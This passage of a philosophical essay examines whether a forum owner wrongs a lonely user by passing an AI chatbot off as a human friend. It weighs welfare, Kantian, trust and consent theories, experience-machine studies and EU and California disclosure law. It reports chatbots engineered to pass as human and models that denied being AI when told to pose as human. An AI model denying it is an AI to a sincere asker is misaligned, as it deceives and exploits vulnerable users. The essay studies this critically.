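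| To make friends in her new town | Unknown | Strong, and depends on what she would otherwise have done |

The argument about false beliefs concerns the second row. The deception does not frustrate the desire in the third row, although that row looks worse. If the owner had told Ruth that Daniel was a program, she would still have lacked a human friend, though she would have known it. The last row is a question of cause and effect, which a hedonist would also want answered.

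Ruth's one mistake leads to others. She may believe that Daniel was pleased when the clematis flowered, or that he would wonder about her if she stopped writing. Each is a further false belief that she would presumably rather not have, and it is unclear whether to count them separately. Fehige and Wessels admit that the measuring and calculating remain to be done.

They list what affects the size of a loss but give no formula. Suppose we multiply the strength of each desire by the months it lasts, using invented numbers. Ruth's desire for enjoyable evenings has a strength of 6, and Daniel satisfies it for eight months, which gives 48. Her desire not to be wrong about him has a strength of 4, and its frustration over the same months subtracts 32, leaving her 16 ahead. Suppose the forum then closes and Ruth remembers Daniel fondly for another thirty years, never learning the truth. If she would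 still mind being wrong about him, but only with a strength of 0.1, those 360 months subtract another 36, leaving her 20 behind. So a desire she hardly ever thinks about can reverse the result if it counts for its whole duration.

The owner's duty depends on what else the owner could have done, as well as on Ruth's gains and losses. If Ruth would have enjoyed a labelled Daniel just as much, a label would have kept the 48 and removed the 32. If a label would have made her log off, the deception may have given her evenings she could not otherwise have had, but she probably wanted them largely because she thought she was spending them with a man. On a theory that counts whether her desires were met, not whether she believed they were, Daniel never met that one. Much of the 48 then disappears, leaving only whatever she wanted from pleasant evenings regardless of who was there.

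The theory also implies an unexpected ranking of the three versions. In version B Ruth's false belief ends after eight months, so it harms her less than in version A, where it continues. Her distress is an additional harm, and may well be the larger one. In version C, her question shows that she wants the truth about Daniel strongly enough to ask for it, so the same false belief harms her more. Fehige and Wessels set aside how a false belief is caused, so on this argument alone the lie adds no harm. But most people also want not to be lied to, and the lie would frustrate that desire too.

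Ruth may not be the best judge of what she wants. For Fehige and Wessels, desires are dispositions, such as what she would want if she calmly imagined something fully, correctly and vividly. She might believe that she wants a man for a friend when an answer at nine in the evening would satisfy her, or say that she wouldn't mind an AI and be mistaken. Fehige and Wessels correctly note that someone else may see a person's desires more clearly than she does, but an owner who profits from Ruth's company would have an interest in believing this about her.

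### Objections

A hedonist will insist on the experience requirement, which Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, traces to a common feeling that a harm has to "touch" a person. On a milder version, desires matter too, but a frustrated desire is bad for a person only if she believes it is frustrated. On either view, Ruth loses nothing of this kind in version A, and in version B her loss begins on the day she finds out.

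Fehige and Wessels reject both requirements because the requirements would weaken the idea that what counts is whether something is desired. This is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who never accepted that idea. The example of the novel is a better reply. Mary wanted her book to come out, not merely to die believing that it would. If her desires matter because they are hers, it is odd to replace the desire she had with one she didn't have. A hedonist can still answer that nobody benefits from a fulfilled desire they never learn about. The two sides then have the same disagreement as in Nagel's case.

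Preference-hedonism, as Derek Parfit calls it, is a position in between. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* he retells the story that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A preference-hedonist says that the torment was better for Freud because he preferred it. But only preferences about mental states count, so nothing outside the mind affects how well someone's life goes. Ruth's evenings gave her the mental states she would have chosen, so on this view too, she was not harmed in version A.

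Parfit also raised the worry that some desires are too remote to matter. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger does recover. If the fulfilment of any desire makes your life better, the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life better, which he finds implausible. Fehige and Wessels's theory has no restriction that would exclude such a case. They consider the related complaint that their argument would apply to anything people want, so that childlessness would also be part of a harm for someone who wants children, and they accept this without hesitation.

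The usual repair is to count only desires about one's own life, which narrows the argument somewhat. If you believe a mountain is 200 metres taller than it is, you are wrong about something you would prefer to be right about, but the mistake has little to do with your life. Ruth's mistake clearly still counts, because it is about who she has been telling her troubles to for eight months.

Some people wouldn't care if they learned the truth. Suppose that Ruth, if told everything, would say that the evenings were lovely and she doesn't mind what Daniel is. Fehige and Wessels concede that such a person has not suffered the harm they describe. They think this counts in favour of their view, because demanding respect for truth from people who have no desire for it would make an idol of truth. To show that a deception can be harmless, they adapt an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. An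 advertisement for the painkiller Anacin-3 told people that hospitals recommended its active ingredient more than any other pain reliever, and some readers would conclude that hospitals recommended the brand. In Fehige and Wessels's version, nobody has harmed or wronged readers who aren't curious about this and never act on the belief.

Ruth acts on her belief most evenings, so it is not idle like that one. The exception covers her only if she would have acted the same way knowing the truth and wouldn't have minded being wrong. Some people must be like this, and for them this view and the hedonist's agree.

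Fehige and Wessels also sketch an argument that nobody can fail to care about having false beliefs, though they don't defend it. Suppose that believing there is a frog in front of you means having something in your mind, say a picture of a frog, that tends to appear if and only if a frog is there. Then Mary, who wrongly believes that there is a frog in front of her, tends not to picture frogs when there are none. Suppose too that for human beings a tendency to do something is a desire to do it. Then Mary desires not to have her false belief, and so does anyone else who has one. They suspect that some step will fail, and the account of desire looks like the weak one, since people tend to blink at bright lights without wanting to.

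Nozick would say that the indifferent Ruth has lost something anyway. He says the connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. Weijers poses a dilemma for anyone who says that deception is bad for us because we don't want it. Either the desire not to be deceived is arbitrary, and fulfilling it would often do us no good, or we have it because we think the truth is valuable, and that value explains the harm. Fehige and Wessels can reply that people's wants count without outside approval. But then the harm depends on the person, so the owner of a forum with thousands of members would harm some of them and not others by the same silence, without knowing which. Nozick's view avoids this, but he has to explain why something is missing from the life of a woman who has all the facts and doesn't miss it.

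### Experiments on the experience machine

Fehige and Wessels's claim that most people want the truth for its own sake is psychological. Philosophers long took people's refusal of the experience machine as evidence for a similar claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Weijers listed 28 scholars who had written that the thought experiment refutes theories that only mental states matter to well-being. Since 2010, several researchers have tested whether people refuse because they value reality.

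The main rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with a study in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. They could swap freely, but only about 10 percent did. People who refuse to give up their whole lives for a machine might be showing the same reluctance.

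De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested whether people care about reality above all. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place in an experience machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 percent preferred to stay, and 50 percent still did when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If reality mattered most to them, few should have turned down Monaco. He concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have known, whether it is real or not.

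The groups had only 24 students each, so one answer changed a result by about four percentage points. Because the students were asked to imagine themselves already in the machine, status quo bias now favoured the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. He first gave 79 people Nozick's original case, and 16 percent said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, for example that the machine might break down.

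He then asked 82 people about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. Boris had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences there. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he will not remember choosing. The machine would be best for him, according to 54.5 percent of participants. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, used intermediate versions of the case to break down the change in support. Removing irrelevant details raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more.

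Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris would be much happier in the machine. Someone could think that reality is good for us and still prefer the machine for Boris because the extra pleasure outweighs that good. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 of them (90 percent) chose reality.

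The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated the complaint. Participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People without a preference would also have split about evenly between the boxes.

Weijers also raises what he calls the freebie problem against comparisons like Rowland's and Kagan's. If two lives feel the same and one of them also contains truth, people can choose truth without giving up any happiness. Anyone who is less than completely certain of hedonism should choose that life, just as they should accept free insurance. Their choice shows only that they think truth *might* be worth something. A fair test has to make them give up some happiness for truth.

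Weijers proposes a case that resembles Ruth's. Jenny and Fred are married atheists who love discussing the arguments against religion. Fred secretly converts to an obscure faith but goes on talking as an atheist because Jenny enjoys it, and his new religion makes him a more attentive husband. They die together in a balloon accident, so she never finds out. A second Jenny's husband keeps no such secret, but her marriage and her life are less happy. Weijers asks which Jenny had the better life, and he expects people to side with truth less readily than they do in the businessman's case. He gives no figures for this case.

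Jenny's case is closer to Ruth's than the businessman's is, because her deceiver means well and she benefits from what he does. But Jenny is right that Fred loves her and is mistaken about one of his opinions, whereas Ruth is wrong about what she has been talking to.

The studies suggest that most people give reality some weight, but that about half would trade it for a large gain in happiness. Unless the freebie problem explains all of Rowland's result, these findings fit a harm that is real but can be outweighed. They don't fit the older assumption that nobody sensible would plug in. Bramble argues that bias in our choices doesn't matter, because we can ask instead whether plugging in would be best for someone, and most people answer no. But when Weijers asked almost exactly that question about Boris, a narrow majority said yes.

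People's choices also depend on what the alternative to ordinary life is. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 29 percent of participants accepted the machine, while 53 percent accepted a pill that provides pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world. Ruth also keeps nearly all of her contact with the world, so people might judge her situation more leniently than life in the machine. Unlike her, though, people who take the pill need not believe anything false.

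Other people may matter more than reality as such. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) describes Basil Smith's reply to de Brigard that wanting to keep the people and places you know is perfectly rational, not a bias. Weijers tested this by asking people about an imaginary machine that gives each user improved copies of her friends and family. Of 140 people, 42 percent said accepting a place in it would be best for them. He told another 101 that their friends and family had already entered machines of their own and could not be contacted in reality, and 68 percent accepted. He concludes that reality without familiar people is worth much less to us.

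Ruth has moved to a town where she knows nobody, so she is nearer to the second group than most people are. A forum owner could say that two-thirds of people in her position would accept simulated company, but those participants were choosing between never seeing their families again and seeing copies of them. Ruth could still get to know her neighbours, and she had an allotment society. The participants also knew what the machine was when they chose it.

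Weijers also looked at who would enter. In his first group, people who had felt depressed more of the time in the past week were more willing, as were those interested in virtual reality. He tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. If the link with depression holds, the people most likely to end up like Ruth may also care less than others about whether their company is real. On Fehige and Wessels's account, that would make the harm to them smaller, unless low spirits lead people to misjudge what they would want on calm reflection.

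De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again attributes much of the refusal to status quo bias and risk aversion. He also points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning and fulfilment there. Their experience supports the idea that a good life can include simulated surroundings. It is less relevant to Ruth, because people in Second Life know that it is virtual and are often talking to other human beings.

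## The view that deception wrongs a person even without harm

If Ruth would not mind learning what Daniel is, Fehige and Wessels must accept that her false belief did not harm her in the way they describe. Other philosophers think she would still have a complaint, because they judge what the owner did rather than how her life went. On this view, the owner had no right to decide what Ruth would believe about her own evenings, just as the treasurer has no right to bet your savings on a horse, however much you gain. Most of these philosophers draw on Immanuel Kant, who held in the eighteenth century that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends.

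### Respect for Ruth's own reasoning

Kant wrote that the victim of a false promise cannot possibly agree to the way the other person treats her. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard takes this literally. Even a victim who doesn't care about the money never gets the chance to agree, because a lie works only while she doesn't know about it. Suppose a friend asks to borrow money and promises to repay it, and you can tell that he won't, but you give it to him anyway because you want him to have it. Korsgaard argues that you have made him a gift while pretending to accept a promise. Nobody can knowingly accept a false promise, because knowing that it is false changes what you are doing.

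If Ruth had seen through Daniel on the first night and written back anyway, she would have been chatting with a program, perhaps happily. Instead, the owner set up a friendship with a man who doesn't exist, and she could take part in it only if she didn't know that. So on Korsgaard's account the owner wronged her in version A from the first evening, whether or not she would have stopped writing had she known what Daniel was. Korsgaard's concern is whether anyone gave a lonely person the chance to answer for herself, while Richards considers what she would say if someone could ask her.

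The British philosopher Onora O'Neill proposes a similar test in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). She argues that using someone means acting towards them on a principle they could not consent to, and that the main ways of doing this are deception and coercion. She thinks the risk is greater in close relationships. Endearments normally convey affection, trust and some commitment, so a person who uses them without any of these gives a false message even if he asserts nothing. People who are close also learn what pleases and frightens each other, which makes it easier both to be considerate and to manipulate. Daniel's messages are full of small signs of affection, and after eight months the program has a long record of what keeps Ruth talking. O'Neill's test doesn't mention benefit, so Ruth's enjoyment of the conversations is not an objection to it.

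In *Autonomy and Benevolent Lies* (1984), Thomas Hill discusses the most favourable case for the owner, a lie told for someone's own good. He distinguishes several meanings of autonomy. One is a right to make certain decisions without interference, and a kind lie can infringe it by changing what a person decides. Ruth decided how to spend some 170 evenings, whom to confide in and whether the allotment society was worth the trouble, all based on a false description of her situation.

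But some lies don't affect any decision. If you falsely tell a dying man that his estranged brother has forgiven him, he may have no decisions left for the lie to affect. Hill thinks there is still a reason not to tell such a lie. Many people hope to live in rational control of their lives, which includes seeing their situation as it is, and someone who invents a happier situation for them disregards that hope. This reason can be outweighed, so Hill and Richards may differ mainly over how much loneliness it takes to outweigh it.

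For all three philosophers, version C is the worst. When Ruth asks Daniel whether he is human, she is using the ability they want others to respect, and the answer defeats it. Version B contains the same wrong as version A for eight months, but the wrong then ends because Ruth can decide what to do about Daniel.

Korsgaard allows some lies. Kant said that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Korsgaard replies that the standard of possible agreement is an ideal for dealings among decent people, and that we may depart from it to keep evil people from using our honesty as their tool. This exception doesn't excuse the owner, because Ruth was trying to grow clematis and had no evil purpose.

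### Sincerity and trust

In *Speech Matters* (2014), Seana Shiffrin separates lying from deception. She argues that we can't see into one another's minds, so we rely on sincere speech to learn what other people think. A liar presents a statement as a report of what she believes when it isn't one. On Shiffrin's view, this misuses our main way of understanding each other and is wrong even if nobody is fooled.

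This account implies that version C is wrong if somebody lied, but it is not obvious who did. A program without beliefs can't misreport them. The owner can, and an owner who instructs Daniel to say that he is human is presenting as true something the owner knows is false. In versions A and B it is possible that nobody lied, though Shiffrin treats deception without lying as a separate wrong. Her reason for valuing sincerity still counts against Daniel in those versions, because Ruth reads his messages to find out what he thinks of her worries about the move, and he may not have any thoughts at all.

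Other philosophers explain the wrong of lying as a violation of trust. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that by entering a conversation we implicitly promise to tell the truth. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), called lying a breach of faith, because the liar gives the hearer a right to expect the truth and then violates it. These accounts fit version C well. In version A it is harder to say who broke faith with Ruth. She trusts Daniel, who on most views isn't a person. But she also trusts whoever runs the forum, at least enough to assume that its members are people.

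The philosopher Annette Baier proposed a test for trust of this second kind in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Roughly, a trust relationship is morally sound only if it would survive each party knowing what the other relies on. If Ruth relies on the owner to keep the forum free of spam, the owner can know this without damaging the relationship. But the owner relies on Ruth not to find out about Daniel, and that reliance fails as soon as she learns of it. So in version A the relationship fails Baier's test every evening, even though no one says anything false.

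Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, adds that conversation itself creates expectations of truthfulness and an interest in mutual understanding. A human-like program raises the same expectations but cannot meet them, since it doesn't distinguish between believing something and saying it. The companies behind such programs also have a strategic interest in keeping users talking in order to learn more about them. Heesen is mostly discussing companions that people know to be AI. She thinks labeling a program as AI is a precondition for upholding these expectations but not a complete remedy.

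The philosopher John Danaher disagrees about part of this. His *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. A robot may mislead you about the outside world, as Daniel would if he told Ruth to expect a frost that nobody had forecast. It may seem to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as critics would say of Daniel's sympathy. Or it may hide a capacity or inner state that it does have. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from you while a hidden camera keeps recording.

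He thinks that the false appearance of an inner state is usually not deception. His partner can't inspect his feelings for her and has to judge them by what he does. He argues that if behaviour is good enough evidence between people, it is good enough for a robot that behaves consistently and completely as though it cared. An affectionate message is therefore not deceptive merely because a machine sent it. If this is right, the wrong does not lie in Daniel's kindness, and Weizenbaum was mistaken to call "I understand" a lie.

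That argument doesn't excuse the claim to be human. Danaher is discussing whether robots have feelings when their users know they are robots. Whether Daniel is a man is a different kind of question, and the owner already knows the answer. Danaher also requires a robot's signals to be consistent with one another, which counts against Daniel over time. A man who writes every evening but can never speak on the telephone or meet for coffee is inconsistent in the way that eventually gave Ivana away.

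Danaher takes hidden capacities much more seriously and calls hiding them betrayal. He borrows his account from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as buying a coffee, with thick ones, such as friendship. Shared history, shared meaning and a sense of belonging hold a thick relation together, and the parties owe each other loyalty. Typically the betrayer keeps up the signs of closeness while working with a third party to undermine the relation. In Ruth's case the third party would be the owner, who can read everything she tells Daniel and whose interests Daniel serves. Danaher thinks the greater good can justify ordinary deception more easily than betrayal. If so, the benefits Richards has in mind would have to be larger to excuse the owner.

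Whether this is betrayal depends on whose motives a robot's signals serve and whether those motives are benign, which Danaher calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of the handsome Christian, and Roxane falls in love with a man who is partly an invention. An owner who hid the arrangement but acted only for Ruth's good might be a benign Cyrano. But Roxane at least loved the person who wrote her letters, and no such person wrote Ruth's.

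Danaher admits the irony that, on his view, a robot can betray you only if its friendly signals built a real relation. Someone who thinks Ruth and Daniel had no real relation can't also say that Daniel betrayed her. Margalit seems to regard thick relations as uniquely human, and a critic who agrees with him has to fall back on Ruth's relation to the owner, which is thinner but is between two people. Danaher mentions that lawyers and trustees owe loyalty even without friendship. A host who runs a confidant for lonely members might owe something similar, though Danaher notes that the law would have to extend these duties to such cases.

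### Surprise parties, pen names and good manners

Most people accept some deceptions, so an account on which all deception is wrong is probably mistaken. Suppose a friend tells you on your birthday that just the two of you are going out for dinner, then takes you to a surprise party. Korsgaard's test seems to imply that this wrongs you, because you couldn't have agreed to this surprise and still been surprised. A defender can answer that you could agree to the practice, since you know that friends throw surprise parties and people who hate them usually say so. Your friends also reveal the deception themselves within hours, and your trust in them is intact, so the party passes Baier's test too. Shiffrin's account is harder to reconcile with the party, because your friend said something plainly false. Her defender might say that this is a very small wrong, or that you shouldn't rely on what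 friends tell you about the evening of your birthday.

Ruth had no chance to say that she hates this kind of surprise, and in version A nobody ever tells her. An owner who had always planned to tell her would be closer to the friends who hide behind the sofa for a surprise party. But Ruth would learn that she had been confiding in an AI for eight months, which is more serious than a guest losing a quiet evening.

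Pen names are a better comparison for a forum, where half the members use invented names. Many readers thought a clergyman had written George Eliot's first stories. The author was Marian Evans, but they still got the stories they had paid for, and readers know that authors use pen names. If Daniel were really a retired nurse called Susan, most members would say that the forum's customs allowed it. Ruth might feel foolish, but she would still have been talking with the person who wrote the messages.

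The custom doesn't cover everything. In the early 2000s the American writer Laura Albert published as JT LeRoy, supposedly a young man with a history of abuse and prostitution, and kept up long telephone friendships in his voice. When the truth came out, some of the people who felt wronged had spent hours comforting him, so their complaint was about more than a pen name. Daniel resembles LeRoy more than Eliot, except that LeRoy's friends were at least talking to a real person.

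Kant excused politeness in his *Anthropology* (1798) because everyone knows courtesies aren't meant from the heart, so they deceive nobody. Shiffrin says something similar about thanking someone for an ugly present, a setting in which everybody understands that remarks aren't presumed to be sincere. Ruth makes allowances of this kind herself, and probably assumes that Daniel is sometimes kinder about her photographs than they deserve. But she is allowing for a man who exaggerates, not for the possibility that Daniel is an AI.

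Some friendly pretences are harder to excuse. In Richards's Lunch case, the office worker believes that his colleague enjoys his company. Korsgaard and O'Neill would have to say that she wrongs him a little, which many people would deny. Korsgaard and O'Neill could reply that the wrong is pro tanto and that half an hour of kindness outweighs it. They could add that she would be embarrassed if he found out, which suggests that she had something to be embarrassed about.

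*How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares speaking machines and computer games with stage magic. People who buy tickets to a magic show know they will be tricked, and someone who opens a companion app is in much the same position. Ruth didn't know she was talking to an AI. If AI accounts became so common on forums that every newcomer expected them, her position would be closer to the audience's, and the owner's silence would mislead her less.

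### When silence deceives

Chisholm and Feehan hold that you deceive by omission when you deliberately let someone keep a false belief that you could have corrected. This definition is broad enough to include anyone who lets a stranger on a train take them for a teacher. It helps to ask whether the silence itself conveys anything. If a restaurant marks every dish that contains nuts, the absence of a mark means that a dish has none. On a gardening forum, people take an unmarked account to belong to a gardener. The owner knows this and relies on it to make members believe that a gardener is behind Daniel's account.

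Operators who want a program to pass as human usually do more than stay silent about what it is. For a week of texting, Gressel and colleagues had to build software around their language model that broke long replies into bursts, added small typing errors, waited some minutes before answering and went offline overnight. When a conversation lapsed, the program sent a light message to restart it. The typing errors weren't false statements, but their only purpose was to make the reader believe something false. If the forum's owner built Daniel this way, version A isn't a case of silence.

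But if the owner did nothing of the kind, the closest comparison is the man selling the house with the flooding cellar, who had to tell the buyer about it. Like that buyer, Ruth relies on someone who gains from her mistake, and she can't easily find out the truth, though we don't know whether she would have acted differently if she had known. The owner also created the situation in which she made the mistake, which the house seller may not have done.

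The setting can also create a duty. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the law should ban undisclosed advertising in conversations with AI companions. People reasonably think of such a conversation as a relationship, not a sale, and hidden sales pitches distort all of it, even if each pitch does them very little harm. Daniel doesn't advertise anything, but he asks about the clematis partly so that Ruth will come back to the forum, and she has no reason to suspect this because she thinks she is talking to a friend.

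So the owner may owe Ruth two facts, what Daniel is and what he is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) suggests that the second can matter more. In its experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with a program that argued for a policy. Without any label, the program moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no real difference to the shift (13.1 points) or to how warmly people felt towards it. Telling them what the program was trying to do, and how, cut the shift to 6.3 points. However, 98 to 99 percent of participants already knew that they were talking to an AI, including those who saw no label. They learned little from the label, whereas Ruth would learn from it that Daniel is an AI. The study is therefore better evidence that "this is an AI" is an incomplete disclosure than that it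 is a pointless one.

Once she asks, the owner's position gets worse, but the outright lie may not be the reason. An old tradition holds that misleading is better than lying. In one story, men hunting the fourth-century bishop Athanasius failed to recognise him and asked him where Athanasius was. He answered truthfully that Athanasius was not far away. The usual defence of this view is that the hearers drew the wrong conclusion themselves. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), finds this unconvincing. Her example is a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. You saw him yesterday and he was fine, but you know that he has since died. The answer "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true, but it hardly seems better than a lie.

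If Daniel had answered Ruth's question with "Do I sound like a robot to you?", he would have asserted nothing, and she would probably have laughed and carried on. This seems about as bad as "yes, I'm human." The main difference between versions A and C is that she has asked, which shows that the answer matters to her and gives the owner an easy chance to tell her. The lie does add to the wrong, because Ruth could press Daniel if he dodged the question, but after a flat denial she has nothing more to ask.

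A notice in the terms of service would not have met the owner's duty to disclose. A notice informs people only if they are likely to see and understand it, and an owner who puts one in a document that few users open is relying on them not to see it. The European Commission takes this view of the European Union's rules in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, it is not enough to disclose AI use only in the terms and conditions, in a general statement that services on a website use AI, or through a vague label such as "assistant."

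The Commission also addresses the problem Rollo Carpenter had with Cleverbot, whose users kept believing they were talking to a human despite a notice in front of them. It advises that a system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks or the exchange gives good reason to think the person is confused. So even an owner who had labelled Daniel would have to tell Ruth again if she began asking when he might visit.

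### Owner, developer and model

Korsgaard, Hill and Baier all describe a wrong that one person does to another, but three parties had a part in deceiving Ruth. The model wrote the words, the developer trained the model, and the owner put it on the forum under a man's name.

The model is the least likely to be at fault. To wrong someone you probably have to be able to grasp a reason not to, and it is doubtful that Daniel can. If he can't, he does no wrong, just as a forged letter does none. Danaher points out that we can speak of a machine's goals without supposing that it has a mind, and that the useful question is where those goals came from. Usually they come from the designers, though he allows that a sophisticated machine might develop deceptive goals of its own. Even then the owner would still be to blame, as would someone who knowingly hires a liar.

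Danaher also discusses experiments suggesting that people judge robots by results more than they do humans, so they might accept a robot's well-meant lies. He replies that the experiments used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, not relationships with close companions, and that what people expect of robots doesn't settle what is right.

The owner set up the deception and kept it going, and so bears most of the blame on every account discussed here. The developer has never heard of Ruth, but it knows that some customers will use its model to impersonate people, and it can train the model to answer honestly when asked whether it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues describe such an answer as a central safeguard that users can expect of commercial models.

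Leading AI companies have published rules against deceiving people about whether they are talking to an AI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, let businesses give Claude another name and personality but directed Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. OpenAI's 2023 usage policies required its customers to ensure that their automated systems, including chatbots, told users they were dealing with an AI.

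Models have not reliably followed such rules. In 2025 Gressel and colleagues found that models from three companies denied being AI in every trial when told to pose as human. Those companies have released many models since, but in April 2026 the studio behind the fake dating apps was still running its personas on Claude and instructing them never to admit to being bots.

Part of the difficulty is that a program can't easily tell whether a user is asking sincerely. Someone writing a detective story with a chatbot may ask the detective whether he is human and want him to answer in character, while Ruth types the same words and wants the truth. If the owner has told the model only that it is Daniel, a keen gardener, the model has to infer from the conversation which answer the person wants. A developer could have the model break character whenever there is doubt. That would spoil a few stories,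 but it seems justified to avoid deceiving people in Ruth's position.

An owner who evades a safeguard of this kind is more to blame for doing so. If the safeguard doesn't work and the developer knows it, the developer shares some of the blame, though its duty is to the public in general and it has no relationship with Ruth to betray.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn, by the first exchange at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The EU delayed other parts of the Act, and penalties for high-risk systems are on hold, according to Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI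 Act delay?* (2026).

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A forum owner who had Daniel built and ran him under the forum's name would be a provider. If the owner had bought a finished chatbot from someone else, the duty would normally fall on the seller. The European Commission's guidelines list bots on social networks and AI companions among the systems that Article 50 covers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

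Disclosure is not required when the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, requiring that an average member of the likely audience have almost no doubt. It adds that a person can know chatbots exist without recognising one. A single clear notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people may form emotional attachments, for example to AI companions. An operator is not exempt merely because a human could step in, so the dating studio's part-time workers would not have exempted it. The police may use undercover AI agents if a law authorises them.

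The Commission's reasons for the rule are similar to Hill's. It says that people need the information to make informed decisions and to judge how far to trust what they read, and that disclosure helps uphold personal autonomy and human dignity. None of these reasons requires proof that a conversation did harm.

California's older bot law, as LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) summarises it, forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only where the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Nobody is selling Ruth anything, so the law probably doesn't apply to Daniel. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a bill to widen the law would have required bots to identify themselves in their first message and answer truthfully when asked. Microsoft supported the bill, but a committee has held it since August 2025.

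The state's companion chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), comes closer. It requires an operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human. The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which describes Daniel well. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours. The law exempts bots used only for a business's operational purposes. An owner might argue that keeping a forum busy is such a purpose, but the argument looks weak because Daniel plainly does more than that.

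A California law signed on 28 September forbids businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue to represent a customer service chatbot as human (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). The state's law on companion chatbots requires a notice but contains no explicit ban on a companion saying "yes, I'm human." Other chatbot laws that the governor signed that month aim to protect children. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that they include limits on chatbot sessions.

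| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Daniel in versions A and B | Daniel in version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies | Breach, as Ruth gets no notice | Further breach, as he denies it when asked |
| California bot law | In force | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| California companion chatbot law | In force | Breach, if a reasonable person would take him for a man | Same breach, as the law has no rule about answers |
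| California customer service chatbot law | Signed, probably effective from January 2027 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California bill to widen the bot law | Held in committee | Would have been a breach | Would have been a second breach |

In both places the duty to tell Ruth arises before anything has gone badly for her, but California is stricter about who can enforce it. A person may sue under the companion law only if she has suffered "injury in fact," and can then recover the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation. In version B Ruth could point to her distress, and perhaps to the evenings she would have spent elsewhere. In version A she doesn't know she has anything to sue over. If someone sued on her behalf, the owner's lawyers would argue that she had lost nothing and had been very happy.

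## The view that the person never consented

The owner could say that Ruth consented, since she wrote to Daniel on some 170 evenings, nobody made her do it, and people who come back to something night after night have usually agreed to it. Defenders of the consent view reply that she agreed to the company of a man called Daniel, and there was no such man. Korsgaard asked whether anyone in Ruth's position could have agreed to the deception, but the consent view depends on what Ruth herself agreed to, and so on what she would have refused.

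### Dougherty's argument

People are most used to thinking about consent in the case of sex, and Dougherty (2013) argues in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong, even if the lie was about a job or a hair colour. This is because it is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent, meaning consent that gives permission, and anyone who deceives another person into sex lacks that consent. Most people think such lies are sleazy but minor, a view Dougherty calls the Lenient Thesis.

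Here, "deceiving someone into sex" covers only deception that hides a deal-breaker. Pretending to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation doesn't normally count, even if the two later have sex.

Dougherty supports the premise about seriousness with a theory of rights. We have rights over our bodies and property, and when we consent, we waive a particular right for a particular person. How wrong it is to violate a right depends on how much it matters to us to control that part of our lives, so an uninvited touch is worse than an uninvited walk across the lawn. A violation can be wrong without causing harm. Someone who has sex with a comatose patient, leaves no injury and escapes detection has still done something terrible. The right at stake in Ruth's case is much less important, but the example shows how she can be fully wronged in version A although she never feels it.

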